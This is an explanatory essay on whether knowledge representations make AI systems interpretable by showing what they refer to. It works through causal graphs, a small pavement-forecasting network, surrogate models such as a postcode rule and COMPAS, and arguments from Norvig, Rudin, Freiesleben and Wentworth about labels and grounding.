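# Can knowledge representations make AI systems interpretable by showing what they refer to in the world?

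## What does it mean to interpret a representation?

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with how a program stores information about the world in a form it can reason with. Classically, the program keeps facts and rules in a knowledge base, and a separate procedure draws conclusions from them. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a toy example. Its knowledge base contains the fact `bird_eats_apple` and a rule that `apple_is_eaten` follows from that fact, so the program can conclude `apple_is_eaten`. It cannot conclude `switch_1_is_up`, because the rule for the switch also requires `sam_is_in_room`, which does not follow from anything in the knowledge base. Other systems store such information in graphs, whose nodes stand for things or events and whose links stand for relations between them.

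Neural networks learn information from examples instead of having people write the facts in. A network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Given an input such as a photograph, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A photograph of an oak might produce a list that begins 0.3, 0, 1.7, and a photograph of another oak might produce a similar list. Researchers call these lists learned representations.

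A representation of either kind is an internal state or structure that stands for something and can represent it correctly or incorrectly. Interpretability research tries to make AI systems understandable to people. One influential view is that we interpret a part of a system by finding out what that part stands for in the world.

### A graph and a network for the same pavement

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, draws a causal graph with five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on; rain and sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet; wetness affects whether it is slippery. Season has four values and the other variables are either true or false. The graph lets one write the probability of any complete combination of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes (the bar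 reads "given"):

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

A full table of the 64 combinations needs 63 independent numbers, while the product needs only 17. The product needs fewer because it relies on claims about the world, some of which Pearl makes by leaving out arrows. For example, he draws no arrow from season to slipperiness, which amounts to claiming that the season affects slipperiness only through things like wetness.

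*How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) assigns probabilities to a nearly identical graph, with cloudy weather in place of the season. Half of all days are cloudy. On a cloudy day, the chance of rain is 0.6 and the chance that the sprinkler is on is 0.1. On a clear day, it never rains and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.7. If it rains, the sprinkler is on, or both, the road gets wet with probability 0.9, and a wet road is slippery with probability 0.8. The chance that a day is cloudy and rainy, the sprinkler is on, and the road is wet and slippery is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0216, or about one day in 46.

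Such a graph is causal, rather than just a compact table of frequencies, if the probability of each variable given its direct causes is the same whether one observes those causes or brings them about. Poole and Mackworth state this condition in their chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models*. A person who switches the sprinkler on by hand wets the pavement just as the timer would have, but learns nothing about the season from doing so. Changes in the world can therefore be represented by simple changes to the graph. Pearl represents a broken sprinkler by deleting the links at the sprinkler's node, and a tent over the pavement by deleting the link from rain to wetness. He calls the graph a model of the environment, in contrast to logic, rule-based systems and neural networks, which he classes as models of the reasoning process.

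Now suppose that someone has kept a daily record of all five variables and trains a neural network on it. The network receives the season, the rain and the sprinkler, and must forecast slipperiness. It never receives the column for wet pavement. Training could arrive at a solution small enough to write out. Let *r* be 1 if it rains and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if the sprinkler is on and 0 if not. The weights on the season are zero, since the season tells one nothing more about the pavement once rain and sprinkler are known. The network computes two activations,

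*a* = max(0, *r* + *s*) and *b* = max(0, *r* + *s* − 1),

and gives 0.72 × (*a* − *b*) as its forecast.

| Rain | Sprinkler | *a* | *b* | *a* − *b* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |

If a dry pavement is never slippery, these forecasts match the probabilities above exactly, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A real network would have far more activations and much less tidy weights, but this one already has the important feature that something inside it behaves much like wetness, even though nobody designed it to.

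### Vehicle, label, content and state of affairs

A *vehicle* is the thing that does the representing. In the graph, the vehicle for wetness is the fourth node, which in a running program is a bit of memory holding "true" or "false". In the network, the candidate is the difference between *a* and *b*. Neither number is enough alone, because *a* doubles when rain and sprinkler coincide and *b* stays at zero unless they do. If you plot each pair (*a*, *b*) as a point on a plane, the difference measures how far the point lies along one particular direction, which is why people who study networks often call directions in activation space vehicles.

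A *label* is the human-readable name attached to a vehicle. Pearl's fourth node has the label "Wet". The direction in the network has no label, though an engineer could add one in a comment. The program's calculations work without labels. Labels vary in how much they tell an outsider. *Symbols and Semantics*, another chapter of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes a designer who uses the symbols `kim`, `r123` and `in` and knows what each refers to. A later reader of the file will guess that `kim` is a person, but `r123` could be a room, a road or a resistor.

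The *content* of a vehicle is what it represents as being so, for instance that the pavement is wet. A *state of affairs* is a way things are or could be, such as the pavement's being wet, and it makes a statement true if it obtains. A representation is correct if the state of affairs it represents obtains. If that state of affairs does not obtain, the representation is mistaken but still has its content.

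Pearl's tent example shows why the distinction matters. Someone has covered the pavement but forgotten to update the graph. When it rains, a program that reasons with the old graph sets the node "Wet" to "true". The designer meant that node to stand for wet pavement, and the pavement is dry, so the program is in error. On the same morning, the difference *a* − *b* in the network is 1. Whether that is also an error depends on what the difference represents. If it represents that the pavement is wet, it is wrong. If it represents only that water is coming from the sky or the sprinkler, it is correct, and the error lies in the step from it to the forecast. The record supports both readings. The difference matches "rain or sprinkler" every day, and on days with either, it matches wet pavement nine times in ten. Further study of the two formulas will not decide between the readings, and philosophers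 have several rival theories of what would.

### Two senses of "interpretation"

Logicians and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "interpretation". In logic, to interpret a sentence is to supply missing information about what its words refer to, so that it says something true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until somebody adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" the pigeons in his loft. A formal interpretation likewise assigns objects and relations to the symbols of a language so that its sentences are true or false, but it need not make anything easier to understand.

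In machine learning, interpretability depends on a person being able to understand the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability to explain or present a system's output in terms that a human can understand (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, more precisely define interpretation as starting with an explanation that is hard to understand and producing another that is easier. They hold that a network's output has an explanation however large the network is, because the output can still be derived from the network's weights and inputs. Complexity makes that explanation harder to understand, though how hard depends partly on who is trying to understand it.

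Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes explanation from interpretation differently. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation gives what the output means to a user with a decision to make. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. Definitions vary widely, and according to *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), most work on interpretability defines its subject only informally.

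The logical and machine-learning senses are easy to confuse because a single act can satisfy both. Erasmus and colleagues imagine a system that classifies breast tissue and an explanation that refers to a variable *v*. A doctor who reads that *v* is relevant to the classification does not understand the classification any better. Once she learns that *v* is radiologically white tissue, she can substitute those words for *v* and use the explanation. Giving the symbol a reference has made the explanation more understandable.

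A network can also be interpreted in one of these senses but not the other. "The forecast is 0.72 if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and otherwise 0" is easier to understand than the formulas for *a* and *b*, so it counts as an interpretation of the pavement network in Erasmus and colleagues' sense. Yet it assigns no reference to anything between the inputs and the output. Conversely, a graph with a billion nodes could come with a correct dictionary that gives the reference of every node. The dictionary would interpret the symbols in the logician's sense, but a reader could study it for a lifetime and still have little idea what the system would do next. Someone who claims to have "interpreted" a network therefore may not have established what its parts refer to.

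### Structural transparency and grounding

The word "interpretable" is similarly ambiguous when applied to a whole system. It can mean that people can follow how the parts produce the output. This is *structural transparency*, and a system can have it even if nobody knows what the parts stand for. "Interpretable" can also mean that people do know what the parts stand for, which is a matter of *grounding*, or whatever ties a vehicle to the thing outside the system that it represents.

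A system can pass the first test without passing the second. A stranger who sees the pavement network with its inputs renamed *x* and *y* can work out all four cases on paper and predict the effect of changing any weight. But she can't tell whether the network represents a pavement or a door that opens with either of two keys. She would have the same problem with Pearl's graph if its nodes were labelled only with numbers. John Wentworth argues in the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that much of the apparent clarity of such graphs comes from their labels.

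The opposite case is just as ordinary. Most drivers know that the light on the dashboard stands for trouble in the engine, and have no idea how the software decides to switch it on. For neural networks, Wentworth's post offers the hypothetical case of a neuron that responds robustly and specifically to trees. Whoever found it would know what that neuron stood for. They might still know next to nothing about how the earlier layers pick out trees or what the later layers do with the result. (The word "robustly" hides a good deal here, as Wentworth admits.)

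Which of the two an engineer needs depends on the problem she expects. If she suspects a wrong weight, she needs structural transparency, and the names of the variables hardly matter. If she wants to know whether the forecasts will still be accurate under the tent, she has to know that *r* stands for rain in the sky, and whether anything deeper in the model stands for water on the ground. She can't learn this by following the arithmetic alone, because the tent isn't represented in it.

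Wentworth holds that connecting a system's internals to things outside it is "exactly what interpretability is all about". That claim is stronger than necessary, since structural transparency is useful on its own, but it identifies the part of the problem that inspecting the mechanism doesn't resolve. Explicit symbols usually have labels and learned vectors usually don't, but neither fact by itself connects a representation to what it refers to in the world. Can either kind of representation provide that connection in a form that someone examining the system could find and check?

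## Does statistical approximation take the place of explanation?

Training a neural network doesn't require any of its activations to stand for anything, and some critics conclude that machine learning has given up explanation for imitation. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known version of this charge at a 2011 MIT symposium, when Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky saw some successes and many failures, and he objected to how people defined success. "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data," he said, and he thought this notion was new in the history of science. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes the remark and answers it at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*.

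Chomsky had used bees to make the same point in a lecture the year before, part of which appears in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Nobody, he said, would study how bees communicate by collecting a huge library of videotapes of swarming bees, analysing it statistically and predicting what the bees will do next. Bee scientists instead run intricate, contrived experiments. The example suits the question of reference because a honeybee's dance is a representation that encodes the direction and distance of food the dancer has found. A model trained on the tapes might predict where the other bees fly after a dance without showing its users that the dance is about food.

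The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, replies with the history of the field. Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, began studying bees closely after a distinguished scientist had tested them in the laboratory and declared them colour-blind. Von Frisch found that hard to believe of an animal that visits bright flowers. His student Martin Lindauer logged 25 days in the life of a single bee. In 2005 a team glued radar transponders to bees and tracked 17 of them to measure how well they turn the dance into a flight path. So bee scientists did collect as many observations of bees in natural conditions as they could, and Chomsky's account of their method is wrong. But he is right about their goal, and Liberman agrees that explanation is the key motive of science. A forecast of flight paths could not have replaced von Frisch's discovery of what the dance stands for.

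### Norvig's replies

Norvig breaks Chomsky's position into five claims. One is that engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig answers that success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Chomsky also dismisses the accurate modelling of linguistic facts as butterfly collecting, since science looks for principles. Norvig replies that gathering facts has taken up most of the history of science. He went through the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged every item to be more about accurate modelling than about insight, though he warns that he may be biased. Another claim is that statistical models have been "proven incapable" of learning language. This refers to E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem about learning formal languages from examples. Norvig points out that J. J. Horning showed two years later that the theorem's limits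 do not apply to a learner of probabilistic grammars.

Chomsky's other two claims, that statistical models simulate language in the wrong way and that they are incomprehensible, bear directly on representation. In his view, a speaker starts with a meaning, gives it a tree-like grammatical structure and turns the structure into words. She does not choose the third word of a sentence by looking up the first two in a table of probabilities.

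Norvig agrees about the table, because a Markov model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot handle "I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment". The verb has to agree with "I", but with enough repetitions of "ever", the model no longer has access to "I" when it reaches the verb. Only Markov models have this fault; probabilistic grammars avoid it by using trees and categories of words. Norvig adds that Chomsky thinks mostly about speakers, whereas a listener has to work out from noisy sounds what the speaker most likely meant, which is inherently a probabilistic problem.

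Norvig concedes that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of parameters one at a time, but says one can still study where it succeeds, where it fails and how it improves with more data. This is true, but such study shows how the whole model behaves, not what its parts stand for. His defence of probabilistic grammars also does not apply to neural networks, which have only weights and lack the trees and word categories built into such grammars.

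Norvig also gives an example in which a more accurate model offers less insight. The spelling rule "I before E except after C" is easy to grasp. In a corpus of a trillion words, "I before E" alone picks the right order 79.3% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75.3%, because even after C, IE (as in "science" and "species") is almost three times as common as EI. Norvig says a table with the probability of every four-letter sequence could be ten times more accurate but would not offer concise insight into how spelling works. That insight would require a model that includes phonemes, syllables and the language each word comes from, and training could supply the numbers in that model too.

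Norvig's example of handshakes shows that an explanation, unlike a table of results, lets us work out which changes in the world it will survive. When the US Supreme Court convenes, every justice shakes hands with every other. We can reason that each of *n* justices shakes *n* − 1 hands and that this counts every handshake twice, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2. We can also print a table for courts of zero to nine justices. The formula and the table agree in every case that can arise on a nine-seat court, and Norvig counts them as the same theory, with only reasons such as ease of understanding for preferring one to the other. But if Congress adds a tenth justice, the table has no entry, while the reasoning still applies and gives 45 handshakes.

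### Breiman's two cultures

The "two cultures" in Norvig's title come from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Members of the data modelling culture, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, assume that nature turns inputs into outputs by a fairly simple process. They choose a formula meant to mirror that process and estimate its parameters from data. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture use any function that predicts well, however complex, and do not expect its form to resemble the natural process. Norvig thinks Chomsky really objects to algorithmic modelling, because it describes what happens without explaining why.

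Breiman's complaint about data modelling, as Norvig reports it, is also about what a formula refers to. If the formula does not mirror nature, conclusions drawn from its parameters are about the formula rather than nature. (Norvig recalls an engineer on the Viking missions who said that his job was to land on the geologists' model of Mars.) Quite different formulas often fit the same data about equally well, so a good fit does not establish that a formula's parameters stand for anything real.

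In *The Two Cultures* (2021), a reply to Breiman, the statistician Robert Kass says that Breiman held statistical models to a standard they cannot meet by requiring them to represent well-established mechanisms. Good statisticians, he says, treat their models as approximations and try to find out what would make them fail. Kass also criticises cross-validation, the usual test in algorithmic modelling, which checks predictions against data held back for the purpose. Cross-validation assumes that new cases will be statistically like the old ones. He accepts this assumption in much of business and policy but calls it "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where researchers trust results that hold up under different conditions. The pavement network from the previous section would pass cross-validation on data from any number of ordinary days but fail on the first rainy day after someone put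 up the tent.

### What the different approximations leave out

People use "approximation" for three things that each lose a different kind of explanation: a model fitted to data about the world, a theory written by hand and deliberately simplified, and a surrogate model fitted to another model's outputs.

Fitting a model to data does not by itself prevent the model from explaining anything. Norvig observes that Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model, because physicists estimate the gravitational constant statistically from experiments with random errors. But Newton had already defined the other symbols as two masses and the distance between them before anyone estimated the constant. When engineers train a network, the fitting also determines what the internal quantities are. The engineers can trace every multiplication in the trained network, but they may still lack an explanation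 of why the outputs follow from the inputs in the world.

Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, argues that deep networks predict without explaining, and illustrates this with an example from astronomy. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi made 22 observations of Ceres before he lost it in the sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an equation with six adjustable numbers to those observations. Habaraduwa considers this prediction without explanation, unlike Kepler's laws, which explain how planets move. On this view, deep networks also fit equations to data, but with billions of adjustable numbers.

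Whether a fitted model explains anything depends on where its form came from. Gauss took the form of his equation from Kepler's laws, as Habaraduwa mentions, so the six numbers he fitted described an orbit. That is why 22 observations were enough. Kepler had extracted his laws from Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions, as a commenter on the Language Log post points out, but it took Newton to explain them.

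Habaraduwa makes a stronger argument using the physicist David Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Greek myth that the seasons follow from a marriage contract of Demeter's daughter is easy to vary, because it would work equally well with another goddess or contract. A network's internal parts are easy to vary in a similar sense, since training constrains them only through the outputs. In the pavement network, one could double every weight leading into *a* and *b*, halve the weights leading out, and get the same forecasts.

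Hand-written theories leave out detail. The ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, relates the pressure of a gas to the number of molecules *N*, the temperature *T*, the volume *V* and a constant *k*. It does not describe the path of any particular molecule and, strictly speaking, it is false. Norvig says that it still provides insight that one could not get from the true movements of the molecules. Physicists also know what the law leaves out, such as the attraction between molecules, so they know roughly when it will fail. One usually has to test a fitted model to find out when it will fail.

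### A surrogate that agrees in 95 cases out of 100

A surrogate model approximates another model. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* gives the standard definition, in which a surrogate for a model *f* is an interpretable model *M* such that *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*). Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone whose debts exceed a limit, and uses no other information. An auditor who can see only the decisions fits a simpler rule to them, which refuses applicants from Northside and accepts those from Southside. Here are 100 applicants.

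| | Debts over the limit: model refuses | Debts within the limit: model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Northside | 47 | 3 |
| Southside | 2 | 48 |

The postcode rule agrees with the bank's model for the 47 and the 48, which is 95 cases out of 100. But if we change a Northside applicant's postcode to Southside and leave her large debts alone, the rule switches from "refuse" to "accept", while the model's output stays "refuse". If we switch all 100 applicants to the other postcode, the rule's output changes every time and the model's never does. The agreement also depends on who applies. If large debts became equally common in both districts, the rule would match the model in only 50 cases out of 100. High fidelity therefore shows that two models give similar outputs on a certain population, but not that they compute those outputs from the same things. To show that, one would have to compare how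 they respond to interventions. *Causal abstraction* is a formal version of this stricter requirement.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real dispute of this kind. US courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it quite possible that it depends on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Those correlations alone could produce a surrogate rule like "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which would match the outputs but misdescribe the computation. The bank's applicants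 might likewise still object to where the refusals fall, but their grievance would differ from the one the postcode rule suggests.

Her general argument is a dilemma. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and then one could use the explanation and throw the original away. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one case in ten, a person looking at a single case does not know whether hers is the one, and so cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it. Rudin would rather call such things "summaries of predictions", and for high-stakes decisions she wants models that are simple enough to need no separate explanation. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. (Her remedy assumes that short rules in named variables are clear, which Wentworth's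 argument about labels puts in doubt.)

The dilemma does not always hold, because a long formula can sometimes be rewritten in a shorter, clearer form that gives exactly the same outputs. For the pavement network, that form is "0.72 if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and otherwise 0". Rudin could correctly reply that the short form makes the original network unnecessary. But nobody has a general way to find such forms for large networks, so her warning about partial agreement fully applies to them.

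### The defence of explaining models after the fact

Páez draws a stronger conclusion from Rudin's premise. Most philosophers of science require the statements in an explanation to be true, and a surrogate is not a true description of the model it imitates, so it does not explain that model at all. He would drop the word "explanation" and ask whether a surrogate is "true enough" to help someone use the system successfully. The postcode rule might be true enough for a bank employee who wants to estimate next month's refusals, but not for an applicant who wants a loan.

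Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but denies that this disqualifies them. Scientists often learn from simplified models. An interpretable model is also an imperfect approximation of the world, so Oh sees no reason to accept a gap between model and world but reject one between explanation and model. Oh instead requires "bounded factivity", which means claiming truth only within stated limits and knowing where the explanation departs from what it describes. The 95% figure for the postcode rule would not meet this requirement by itself, since it does not show where the other 5% of cases lie or that the rule uses the wrong variable.

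Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue and used several methods to identify which parts of an image mattered to the result. The findings suggested, among other things, that fat cells lie closer to the hormone-producing islets in patients with diabetes. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the difference statistically, controlling for age, sex and body mass index. Because the evidence for the hypothesis came from these measurements, it would stand even if the explanation that prompted it had misdescribed the network completely. The study supports using these methods to generate hypotheses but leaves open whether they describe networks correctly. Oh also admits to relying on a single case and having no measure of how tight the bounds should be.

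Rudin and Oh largely answer different questions. Oh confines the defence to scientific uses, where researchers use the network to learn about something else. Rudin is concerned with high-stakes decisions and finding faults in models. A refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with her application, and the auditor's rule doesn't tell her that just because it suggests an interesting hypothesis about the town.

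*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) suggests a way to keep such questions apart. An explanation method reduces a complicated function to something small, such as a score for each input, just as an average reduces a large set of data to one number. The explanation is therefore a statistic of the function. A statistic has an *interpretation*, in the paper's sense, if it makes an intuitive idea precise and the relation between the two is clear. This kind of interpretation connects a number with a question, whereas interpretation in logic connects a symbol with an object. The postcode rule has an interpretation as an answer to how well a person could guess the bank's decisions from postcodes alone, but not as an answer to why the bank refused her.

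Counterfactual explanations do better here because they give the smallest change to an input that would change the output, which tells an applicant what she would have to do differently. If the limit is £10,000 and she owes £12,000, she has to pay off £2,000. This answer applies only to her, and another applicant may need to pay off more. Methods that score the "importance" of each input do worse, because they often give very different scores for the same prediction and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast them with computability, for which logicians proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent. This was a reason to think that the definitions had captured the intuitive idea. Even a clear interpretation does not prevent misuse. The *p*-value has a precise meaning, but scientists regularly misread it as the probability that the hypothesis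 under test is true.

### Seeing and doing

Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) argue in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* that a network can answer only one of three kinds of question they take from Pearl, because it learns associations between data and labels. That kind is "What if I see?", which covers what one observation suggests about another. The other two are "What if I do?", which covers what would follow from an action, and "What if I had done?", which covers how things would have turned out had one acted differently.

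A numerical example with the sprinkler initially supports this claim. Suppose we train a network on a daily record from the previous section's cloudy-weather graph to forecast rain from the sprinkler alone. The sprinkler is on for 40% of days, mostly clear ones, and on 3% of days it is on and it rains. When the sprinkler is on, the network should therefore forecast rain with probability 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. That is correct for someone who sees the sprinkler running but wrong for someone who switches it on, because switching it on doesn't affect the clouds, so the chance of rain remains 0.3.

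But the network that forecasts slipperiness from the season, rain and sprinkler gives 0.72 for a dry day with the sprinkler on, which is correct whether one finds the sprinkler running or switches it on. It learned from the same kind of record as the rain forecaster, but its inputs include both direct causes of wetness, so the probability is the same in both cases. If the owner had tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to run the sprinkler, the rain forecaster would have learned 0.3, which is also correct in both cases. Networks trained on associations can therefore give correct answers about actions, but they don't indicate which of those answers are correct. To know that, one needs a causal graph or knowledge of how people collected the data.

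The review by Holmberg and colleagues also contains apparent counterexamples. Of the nine papers they examined, they list four as aiming at "What if I do?" explanations and one at "What if I had done?" One paper, for instance, relates an image classifier's decisions to concepts such as "bed", "person" and "horse", so that a user can explain why the classifier chose "bedroom" over "stable". Holmberg and colleagues say that these explanations are valid only for the model in isolation. Anyone with access to a network can answer "What if I do?" about it by changing its inputs and seeing what happens, as with the swapped postcodes, but the answer may not hold outside the network. They cite a classifier trained only on photographs of stop signs on poles. It may no longer report a stop sign if the pole is removed from the image, even though a real stop sign is still a stop sign without its pole.

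### How an approximation can still inform us about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the obstacle to understanding the world through a complex model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. In Oh's account of her view, people may ask how a model works, how something in the world could come about, or how it actually does. A model can suggest how something could come about even if its workings are obscure. Showing that it actually comes about that way requires evidence from outside the model, as in the diabetes study.

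The bank's model is highly transparent because it has a single rule, but nobody can tell from the rule whether people with large debts fail to repay. To find out, someone would have to follow up borrowers, including some whom the model would have refused. We could also learn from a network with a billion weights that certain debts matter more than others, if follow-up studies confirmed it. On Sullivan's view, the link between a model and the world depends on evidence about the model as a whole, which leaves open what, if anything, its internal parts refer to.

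Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, make the same separation more exact. A model is *elementwise representational* if every variable, relation and parameter in it represents something in the phenomenon. Their example concerns a researcher called Laura, who wants to know how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics among pupils in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. She fits a straight line:

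predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a pupil who is average in Portuguese. Each further point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the predicted maths grade, so a pupil with 15 in Portuguese has a predicted maths grade of about 12.3. If a straight line describes the data reasonably well, Laura can read her conclusion directly from a parameter.

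She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available information about the pupils. Its mean squared error on new pupils is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, though some of the improvement must come from the extra information. The network's parameters can't be interpreted individually, because a large weight in the first layer may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model *holistically representational*, meaning that only the model as a whole represents aspects of the phenomenon.

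What the whole represents follows from the way Laura trained it. If one penalises a model by its squared errors, the best possible predictor outputs the average maths grade of all pupils who share a given set of attributes. In symbols it is *m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], where *Y* is the maths grade, *X* the full list of attributes and E the expected value. Laura's network approximates *m*. Her question concerns the average maths grade given the Portuguese grade alone, E[*Y* | *X*ₚ]. To get from one to the other, she averages over everything else:

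E[*Y* | *X*ₚ] = E[*m*(*X*) | *X*ₚ]

Freiesleben and colleagues call a calculation of this kind a *property descriptor* and set it out in five steps. Laura states her question as a mathematical quantity, checks that she could compute it from the best possible predictor, defines the calculation, estimates it from data and works out how uncertain the estimate is. To get the estimate for a Portuguese grade of 14, she runs the network on each pupil who has that grade and averages the predictions. If there were three such pupils and the network predicted 11, 13 and 15, her estimate would be 13. Since teachers grade inconsistently, she also adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points either way.

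Laura's estimates rise clearly between grades 8 and 17 and flatten outside that range, but there are few pupils at the extremes, and the confidence bands there are wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network's distance from the best predictor. To calculate that uncertainty, Laura has to assume that the learning method finds the best predictor on average, which she cannot test. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that without further assumptions the result is only an association. It does not show that lessons in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics.

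The same calculation resolves the postcode problem. Averaged over the people who live in each district, the bank model's refusal rate is 94% in Northside and 4% in Southside. If all 100 applicants are given a Northside postcode and then a Southside one, the rate is 49% both times. The first pair of figures describes how refusals are distributed in the town, while the second shows that the model ignores postcodes. Freiesleben and colleagues call these two aims scientific inference and model audit, and they blame much of the controversy over explanation methods on people confusing them.

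Laura can use a property descriptor to link a network to the world in a way that can be checked, without saying what anything between the inputs and the output represents. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that anyone can do more. They cite a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and studies in which changing a unit associated with a concept did not have the expected effect on the prediction. They conclude that analysing single elements of such models is "a hopeless enterprise". Their evidence is a reason to give up on single units, but a combination of units could still represent something that none of them represents alone, as *a* − *b* may do in the pavement network.

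## Do explicit symbols show what they stand for, or do their labels?

Rudin's short rules help a reader only if the variables' names correctly describe what the variables stand for. John Wentworth gives a reason to distrust such names in his 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is Pearl's sprinkler graph, but he means the argument to cover logical and probabilistic models generally.

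1. A program that reasons with a causal graph uses the arrows and the probabilities. It makes no use of what the names mean.
2. If we replace every name with a random string, the program therefore behaves exactly as before.
3. Interpreting a system means connecting its internal variables to things outside it.
4. The mathematics of the graph does not make that connection, because it stays the same whatever the names are.
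5. To interpret the graph, someone would have to take each variable, ignore its name and find out what in the world it corresponds to. Neural networks pose the same problem, and logic and probability do not solve it.

### The sprinkler graph without its names

We can rename the nodes in the cloudy-weather version of the graph G1 to G5 and keep the arrows and probabilities the same. Wentworth remarks that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of the room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how productive he is the next day. Here are two readings of the renamed graph, the second adapted from his example.

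| Node | Pavement | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | the day is cloudy | it is summer |
| G2 | it rains | the bedroom is hot |
| G3 | the sprinkler is on | she exercises |
| G4 | the road is wet | she sleeps badly |
| G5 | the road is slippery | she gets little done the next day |

Suppose the same probabilities fit both cases, and nothing outside the graph causes G4 or G5. A stranger who has only the renamed graph can work out that G5 is true on 48% of days, because at least one of G2 and G3 is true on 67% of days, G4 then follows with probability 0.9, and G5 follows from G4 with probability 0.8. She can also work out that forcing G3 to be false would reduce the 48% to about 22%, because only G2 could then cause G4, and G2 is true on 30% of days. The owner of the pavement could get this improvement by switching off the sprinkler, and the bad sleeper could get it by giving up exercise. The stranger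 knows which variable to change, but she can't tell which of these actions would change it.

A few clues remain after the renaming. In Pearl's version, the top node has four values, which fits the seasons but also the suits in a pack of cards. Much more generally, logicians can prove that structure of this kind does not determine what symbols refer to.

One might object that causal graphs were never meant to connect names to objects. Wentworth agrees that they don't solve that problem, and says that this is why they don't make a system interpretable. He even suggests that we are lucky deep learning is ahead of its rivals. We can see how little we know about an unnamed node, but naming it "sprinkler" makes us think we know what it means.

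### McDermott's test

Programmers have had a version of this test since the 1970s. According to Ireson-Paine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott ridiculed three bad habits of his colleagues in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) and admitted to having them himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer would like a piece of code to do rather than what it does.

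Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's main example, a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this begs the question. He suggests that the researcher should name the loop "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

McDermott also applied the test to semantic networks, graphs in which programmers stored facts as links between named nodes. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells one case in *Truly Part of You*. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by connecting the node HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. McDermott advised replacing such names with "gensyms", meaningless symbols that the computer generates, and seeing whether one still admires the system. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the program contains only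 the claim that happiness is a G1073, which he thought looked "much more dubious". Yudkowsky replaces HAPPINESS and IS-A as well, and then nobody can tell whether the program is about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

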